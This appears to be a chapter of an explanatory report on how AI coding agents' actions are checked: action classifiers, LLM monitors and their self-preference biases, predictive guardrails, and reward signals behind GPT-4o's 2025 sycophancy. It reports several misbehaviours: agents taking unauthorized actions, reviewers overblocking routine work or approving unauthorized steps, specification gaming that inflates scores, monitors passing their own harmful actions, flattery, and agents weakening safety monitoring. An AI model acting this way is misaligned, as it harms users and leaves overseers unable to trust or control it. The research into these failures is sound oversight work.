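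Misses fell for only one of the three coding agents when Yang and colleagues gave the recorded actions to a more capable checker model from each vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

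Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier command result. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of ticket numbers, but under the answer key it could delete only that user's own files. This limit did not appear in anything the checker could read.

To test whether the missing rules caused the errors, Yang and colleagues gave each request an extra sentence that stated its scope. One sentence limited deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and the component auth. The checkers then judged the same actions again, with and without the extra sentence.

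| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original stress test used the same requests and answer key, so many of its misses probably also depended on rules that the classifier didn't have. The classifier was still partly at fault, because Anthropic's instructions treat anything the user hasn't authorized as forbidden, so it should have blocked the action when a request was vague. But a checker that applied this standard strictly would also have blocked many actions that the user wanted. Without the missing rules, a checker can be stricter or more lenient, but it can't reliably distinguish the actions the user wanted from those it should block.

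Adding command results lowered the average miss rate only when the scope was also stated. Across nine models run in a common procedure based on Qwen Code's checker, the average miss rate was 58% on the original requests and 62% with command results added. With the scope stated, the rate was 9% without command results and 2% with them. The difference was largest for cancelled jobs, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because a command to cancel a job often contains only its number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. A checker that never receives command results, as in Claude Code's original design, can therefore be given the rule and still lack the information to apply it.

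Codex had a different problem. Its reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 unauthorized actions low on authorization and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them. In 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. The reviewer evidently recognised that the user hadn't given permission but approved the actions because it expected little harm. OpenAI could change the rule for approving such actions without having to make the model better at recognising what the user authorized.

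The clearest improvement came from stating the scope of each task at the start, before the agent proposed any action for the checker to judge. When the three agents repeated all the tasks this way, none proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These results are close to best-case because Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the right limits themselves, and the study didn't test incomplete or mistaken ones. An agent could also ask the user when the scope is unclear, but the study didn't measure how often it would need to do so.

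### The Codex reviewer regression of July 2026

A developer can quickly change a reviewer's behaviour by editing its written instructions, without retraining it, but a bad change can spread just as quickly. OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line program on July 9, 2026, according to Vaughan and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). Vaughan says the release included a new prompt for the program's action reviewer. The prompt was supposed to catch more dangerous operations, but the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Vaughan reports that it also blocked scripts that replace old passwords and keys, and routine publishing of software packages.

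OpenAI restored the earlier prompt, request format and tool behaviour in version 0.144.2 on July 13. Vaughan quotes the release note, in which OpenAI attributes the change to a "prompting regression". The quoted text supports Vaughan's account of a faulty prompt and a rollback, but it doesn't list the actions the reviewer had blocked, so those details come only from Vaughan's article. The failure did not involve the classifiers that reroute suspected cyber requests to another model.

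False blocks of this kind are hard for an agent to work around. After a rejection, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route and to continue only if it has a much safer alternative. Uploading code to a programmer's own private repository, for example, has no safer version. OpenAI says the current system ends the agent's turn after three rejections in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A reviewer that wrongly rejects a routine final step can therefore stop a long task just before it finishes.

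Running the new prompt on a stored set of ordinary actions, much as Yang and colleagues replayed theirs, would probably have revealed the problem before release. The set would need many routine uploads and package releases. In OpenAI's April illustration, the reviewer rejected only seven actions in 10,000, so even a large relative rise in false blocks on one kind of command could barely change the overall rate.

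## Language models that judge an agent's conduct

An action classifier judges one command at a time, so it can miss misconduct that doesn't show in any single command. For example, an agent may agree with a user's wrong answer, write code with a security hole, or make a test pass without fixing the program. Developers also use language models as output monitors, which read a whole answer or the record of a whole task and decide whether the agent misbehaved. This only helps while the monitor keeps working, and in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

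### What AutoMonitor-Bench tests

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half contain misbehaviour, and each of these is paired with a harmless sample for the same task, so a monitor can't score well by reacting to the subject alone.

| Category | Samples | Example of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Writing insecure code |
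| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Adopting a wrong answer that the user suggested |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem |

For the first category, the researchers used existing pairs of secure and insecure programs, and pairs of replies to harmful requests for which people had marked their preference. For sycophancy, they added a misleading hint to a question with a known answer, such as a user saying they are certain the answer is D. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested answer with it. For specification gaming, they added temptations, such as a bonus for finishing today, and two reviewers had to agree that the model had pursued apparent success at the expense of the real task.

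The labels are probably least reliable for the harmful requests. People sometimes preferred a harmful reply or rejected one that wasn't misbehaviour.

The benchmark's miss rate is the false negative rate for misbehaviour, and its false alarm rate is the false positive rate.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The monitors' miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, though the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54). Some models did worse than others on both rates, so a developer can reduce both errors by choosing a better monitor, as well as trade one error for the other.

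Changing the prompt mostly produced a trade-off. The table compares a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also asked the monitor to quote evidence of any misbehaviour.

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
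| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Only Qwen3-14B improved on both. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence encourages monitors to read too much into phrases that are easy to quote. Asking for evidence helped less with sycophancy, where the user's influence may be spread through the reasoning.

These false alarm rates would be unworkable in most products. If one response in 1,000 contained misbehavior, only about one in 420 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags would be correct, even with the verdict-only prompt. Its false alarm rate on everyday traffic is probably lower, because many of the benchmark's harmless samples are responses to harmful or misleading requests.

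### What fine-tuning transferred

The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor, using up to 153,581 examples of misbehaviour that was fairly easy to collect. After training on insecure code, its miss rate on the insecure code test fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. Training on sycophantic answers lowered miss rates almost everywhere, but only because the monitor then flagged 64–93% of harmless samples.

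A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern in its miss rates:

| Training data | Insecure code | Sycophantic answers | Gaming in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 60% | 43% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 71% | 90% |
| Full training set | 0% | 19% | 78% |

Training improved the monitor's detection of the kinds of misbehaviour it covered, but even the full training set made the monitor worse at detecting specification gaming, which was new to it. The monitor may have learned that only security holes and flattery count as misbehaviour. This is a serious limitation because developers can't collect examples of tricks that agents haven't tried yet.

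### Monitors that rate their own work

Some coding agents review their own code before submitting it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models rated an action more leniently when it appeared to be their own. Each model rated the same action in two formats. Either a user presented it in a new conversation, or it was in the model's own earlier turn and the user then asked for a rating. Because the action is the same in both, its quality and style can't explain a difference in the ratings.

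GPT-5 wrote patches for software problems and rated whether they were correct. In a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This bias toward its own recent work raised the ratings of broken patches most, and those are the patches a reviewer most needs to catch.

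The effects on safety judgments could be larger. In one test, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches, and the bias made a model five times as likely to approve one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

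When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, as if it had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested self-review on stored examples from another model would therefore think it much safer than it is.

Simply telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch usually changed the average score by less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that labels did matter in a more subjective task. Ten models scored sets of story elements that they or other models had picked from a fixed list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had picked them. The average score was about 4.9 out of 7 when the label said "your own selection" and 4.5 when it named another language model, regardless of which model had made the selection. That difference is about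 7% of the scale, compared with up to about 5% for most of Khullar and colleagues' labels. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

The largest bias is easy to avoid by moving the action into a new context before asking a model to judge it. The action classifiers in Claude Code and Codex already judge actions in a separate call.

### Preference for related models

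A monitor may also favour its own family's text when nothing identifies the author. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers, with 9,312 judgments in all. A judge that often picks its own family's answers may simply be right that they are better, so the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family:

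preference for family f = support from f's own judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, an own-family preference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Part of it may come from familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The order of the answers mattered more than family, since swapping the order reversed 55% of the verdicts.

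Clear criteria don't remove a model's preference for its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code passed tests that a computer could run. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models, though it judged 97% of all cases correctly, so the ratio compares small error rates. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some models showed no clear bias. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

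Some of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may reflect inability rather than favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for equally inferior answers from other models. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 percentage points of that was specific to its own answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance.

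A monitor may pass bad work because it favours output from its own model family or because it can't detect the error. Using a monitor from another family helps against favouritism, but the second problem requires a more capable monitor, whatever its family.

### When forecasts made agents less safe

Some guardrails predict what an action will lead to before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) tested such guardrails in November 2026 with four agents, each using its own model to make the forecasts. In the advice version, the agent could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. A high-risk forecast in the gate version blocked the action, and the agent had to revise it. The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office tasks, where a higher safety score means fewer or less serious violations.

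| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

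Qwen and GLM scored lower on safety when they were given forecasts. The result for Qwen is more convincing, because its score also fell, by 5 to 6 points, when Gemini or DeepSeek made the forecasts. GLM's drop of 1.9 points could be chance, since Qwen's score without forecasts varied by 2 points between runs.

One reason is that the forecasts often missed risks, especially several steps ahead. High overall accuracy hid this because most actions were harmless. Agents also treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of their plans. In one case, an agent drafted a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report without further checks. The evaluator recorded an access violation. Without forecasts, agents sometimes noticed risks themselves, so a falsely reassuring forecast could lead an agent to skip a check it would otherwise have made.

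The gate raised safety on office tasks for all four agents but had mixed results on simulated household tasks. The share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, while GLM's fell from 28% to 21%. These figures are noisy. GPT-5.6 Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22% when advice was available, even though it never requested any.

A gate can fail by allowing an action it blocked earlier. In a simulated household example, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip, and the forecast included advice to switch the strip off first. The simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecast put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the strip still on.

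A gate can also look effective because the agent gets less done. When the researchers reversed every forecast, Qwen's safety score on office tasks rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7.

### Choosing a monitor from the agent's family

The main argument for using a related model is that a developer's strongest available monitor is often its own model. Kezendirane (2026) tested how much a monitor's capability matters in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. A small Llama model processed delivery orders and could inflate its score by dropping orders from the count or marking unfinished ones complete. A monitor had to distinguish these tricks from genuine mistakes.

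The same Llama model was a poor monitor. With one prompt, it caught 13 of 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much better at the task, caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure. The sample is small and the models differ in other ways, but here a more capable, different model was a better monitor than a weak model identical to the agent.

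Gemini's ability didn't carry over to an unfamiliar trick, in which scripted agents raised their scores by adding extra orders. Gemini usually described this behavior correctly but flagged none of the 30 cases, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

The other argument for a related model is context. An agent that reviews its own work already has the whole history, and the developer saves money by reusing computation. But this format produced the strongest self-attribution bias. A separate call to the same model can receive the history as material to judge, though it costs more.

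The main argument against a related model is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similarly two models answer questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement takes both models' accuracy into account. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that answered more like them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

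Changing families may help less than this suggests. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers and found that the main weakness in every family was accepting unfinished tasks as successes. The judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. In Zhao and colleagues' study, gating raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen made the forecasts, but by only 2.7 when Gemini made them and 3.7 when DeepSeek did.

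None of these studies compares related and unrelated monitors of equal ability on the same agent's real work. On present evidence, a developer should probably give a monitor's capability and separate context priority over its coming from a different model family. Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding a second language model, as it did for guards. Kezendirane's two fixed rules caught all 14 known attempts with one false alarm, though they didn't cover the unfamiliar trick. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human review.

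## The reward signals behind GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

A monitor that rates flattery as good work lets a bad answer through, but a reward signal with the same flaw trains the frontier model to flatter people more often. According to OpenAI, something like this happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days.

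### From the A/B test to the rollback

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

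*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the launch from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the best few on small groups of users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests also looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

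The A/B result was weak evidence that the new signal was safe. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the A/B test also measured approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both the training signal and the test.

Expert testers did notice a problem. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning. Either way, the company launched the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Informal "vibe checks" were the only checks that caught anything, though Willison took OpenAI's reliance on them as more evidence that the AI industry relies on vibes.

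The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon shared examples of absurd praise, and some answers were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

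That previous version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. But OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let some volunteers try models before release. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not help if OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by whether people return, since HH did well on that too.

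### How a small bias becomes a large change

Developers usually limit how far reward training can move a model from its starting point. A common way is to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, and β sets how heavily it counts. The best solution gives each answer y to a request x the probability:

new probability(y|x) = old probability(y|x) × exp(reward(x,y)/β) / Z

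Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A fixed difference in reward between two kinds of answer therefore multiplies the odds of one over the other, and a smaller β makes the multiplier larger.

In an invented example, 20% of a model's answers are flattering. They receive 0.5 more reward than the others, and β is 0.25. The multiplier is exp(0.5/0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.4, so the new share is:

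(0.20 × 7.4) / (0.20 × 7.4 + 0.80) ≈ 65%

A mild preference for flattery among raters can produce a reward difference of 0.5. Reward models commonly learn from pairs of answers, and the standard method converts a reward difference d into a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−d)) that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, which is 62% when d is 0.5. Raters who choose the flattering answer 62% of the time could therefore produce a model that flatters 65% of the time. This conversion doesn't apply directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which come from single answers.

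The same formula shows how a new signal could outweigh an old one. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.5 lower than other answers, the thumbs signal scores them 1.5 higher, and the two weights add up to 100%.

| Weight on thumbs signal | Net reward for flattery | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 3% |
| 10% | −0.3 | 7% |
| 25% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | +0.5 | 65% |

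The example also shows why testing changes separately can mislead. Starting from the first row, a change that adds 0.25 to the net reward for flattery would raise the share from 3% to 8%, which a tester could easily overlook. Three such changes together would raise it to 40%. The example can't reproduce the incident, because OpenAI's changes to memory and data may have worked differently and its two accounts don't give the weights or a value of β.

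### When reward training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this formula, with β written as its inverse, to work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Under gentle training, comparing average rewards is enough, but under strong training, a few very high rewards can decide the result.

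For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other 5% score 1. Agreeing answers have the lower average score, so a developer who compared only averages would expect training to make them less common. If they start at 20% of answers, their share falls slightly with β at 1 but rises to about 46% with β at 0.25.

The starting share of flattering answers matters too. If it had been only 1% in the earlier example, the same reward difference would have raised it to about 7% instead of 65%. When a model already gives the right answer almost every time, training has little flattery to amplify.

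Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest, so a reward model's overall effect depends on the mix of prompts.

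*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five open reward models stopped favouring a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The rates ranged from 22% to 55% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 25% to 87% on school maths problems. The researchers tried to remove the internal direction associated with agreement, but this raised one model's rate on the maths problems from 76% to 89%.

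Developers can also subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward model's score. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the invented example, it is 0.5, the size of the unwanted bonus. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so using it requires a reliable way to recognise false beliefs and veiled agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training.

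### Whether people prefer flattery

OpenAI's explanation depends on users' feedback favouring agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak tendency of this kind in three datasets where people chose between pairs of answers. In most pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which used paid workers. The figure was 52% in Community Alignment, which was collected in five countries and designed to capture diverse values.

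A 59% preference is close to the 62% in the invented example, so strong training could still amplify it. But much of the preference was reasonable, because the user was right. The collections differed most when users were wrong on a moral or personal matter. In those cases, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but the less agreeable one by 2 points in Community Alignment. OpenAI said after the incident that it hadn't fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Feedback from such conversations may be especially likely to reward flattery.

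Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude instructed the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model using judges that emphasised each of 20 values or its opposite. Emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 3 points after 1,000. They had picked values that seemed likely to cause the problem. Among 20 random values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

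Meta ran the closest public equivalent of OpenAI's change. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart reaction. It then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested them on real users.

| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
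|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every message. Its tone also became more cheerful. Someone who looked only at the reactions would have released the third version. The experiment is good evidence that even a modest weight on users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality, but Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the model agreed with more false claims. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it would have done little to prevent that.

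### Other sources of sycophancy

Reward training may amplify sycophancy without creating it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from before and after the later stages of training. Even the models without later training shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor. They mostly kept their answer when a user objected afterwards without giving a reason, but every model with later training gave in to such objections more often than the model it came from. So the share of flattering answers in the formula may start well above zero, and later training can also add a new kind of flattery.

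*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which sycophancy arises without any reward for agreement. A company wants its AI to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often, so the AI can avoid scrutiny by staying close to what users already believe. If this happens in practice, removing the thumbs signal would leave some of the incentive for sycophancy in place.

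### Testing for sycophancy before release

A test for flattery has to distinguish inappropriate agreement from agreement with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each labelled as making a false, disputed or unverifiable claim, and had a language model judge whether each answer should have pushed back. The judge matched human labels about 92% of the time. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%.

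Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. OpenAI had said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. These results suggest a broad effect, although the profiles were synthetic and may have been more detailed than a real product's memory. A developer who tests a model without memory may underestimate sycophancy in the product. Yao and colleagues found that a suggestion in the question and a later objection affect models differently, so testing only one kind of pressure can also mislead.

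Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's sycophancy scores have improved since the incident. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark results site Wizwand, lists a prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's fast model and 4 for its reasoning model.

OpenAI now also tests for related harms. It reported that, on a set of difficult conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance rose from 51% to 98% between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5's fast model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model in long conversations with simulated users and graded every message instead of just the last. This is closer to how the worst flattery developed in 2025. A model could still do well on these tests and praise a bad business plan.

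### How much of OpenAI's account outsiders can check

Users could see that weekend that ChatGPT had become more flattering, and its recovery after the rollback shows that the update was responsible. It is much less certain which part of the update caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but it comes from the same internal investigation.

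According to the first account, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, but the second says the update introduced a reward signal based on that data. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in another way, such as to choose training examples. The March version was already too flattering, so a signal added in April can't explain all of the problem.

The studies by Meta and by Shapira and colleagues make OpenAI's explanation plausible, because they show that users' reactions can change a model's tone and that optimisation can amplify a reward for agreement. They can't show how large the effect was in GPT-4o. To show that, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model with and without the thumbs signal, keeping the other changes, and publish the sycophancy scores. Its accounts describe no such comparison. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's word that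 the primary signal had been restraining flattery. The company had little reason to invent a mistake, but it had reason to present it as narrow and easy to fix.

According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects. The records could include the reward weights and the full A/B results, though a subpoena doesn't make them public.

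## Reward models with biases of their own

Outsiders can't inspect the reward signals that OpenAI used for GPT-4o, but academic and open-source developers have published many reward models. Anyone can give one a request and an answer and see the score, and researchers have used these models to look for preferences that no developer intended. Other researchers have deliberately trained models on flawed scores to see what the models learn.

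### How preferences become a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next token with one that returns a single number, then trains it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The standard method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use it to predict the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for request x:

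P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x,A)) / (exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B)))

Here r(x,A) is the reward model's score for A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Training minimises the average of this penalty over all the pairs:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer))

The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

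Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to both answers' scores changes nothing. The formula also doesn't directly limit the scores of answers unlike any in the training pairs. Those scores probably depend heavily on what the language model learned in pretraining, which used far more text than any collection of preferences contains.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models derived from Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those derived from Google's Gemma 2. Testing every token finds each model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers without anyone having to guess them.

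The researchers then compared the models' rankings of more than 7,300 things, people and concepts with votes from a public website. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the voters. Ignoring ties, two reward models would order a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, and a model and the voters would do so about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

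The website's users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures. This may explain some of the mismatch between the models and people, but it doesn't explain why the models differed from each other.

One of the more worrying differences is in the ranking of "Black people", which the voters placed about 203rd and the models placed 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may be the cause. If many rejected answers in the training pairs insult a group, a reward model can learn to give a low score to any mention of that group. A headline model trained on such scores might avoid discussing the group even when a user asks a reasonable question.

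The reward models also agreed with people less about the worst items than about the best ones. Raters normally pick the better of two answers, and the researchers suspect that this trains a reward model to distinguish good from excellent more sharply than bad from terrible. The distinction between bad and terrible may matter more for safety training.

### Values inherited from the base model

The same developer had trained two of the ten models on the same preferences, yet the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was a general pattern. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing, and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual achievement,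 such as "success") and *communion* (relationships, such as "friends").

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43), a medium-sized effect. The models also differed on words about authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity, though less consistently.

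Both Llama-based and Gemma-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma. Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

The original language models showed the same split before any reward training. Christian and colleagues confirmed this partly by running the exponential formula for reward training backwards, to find the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model:

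implied reward = β × ln(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability) + constant

They weighted the result to exclude tokens that neither model would ever produce. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, and the difference mostly grew as the models got larger.

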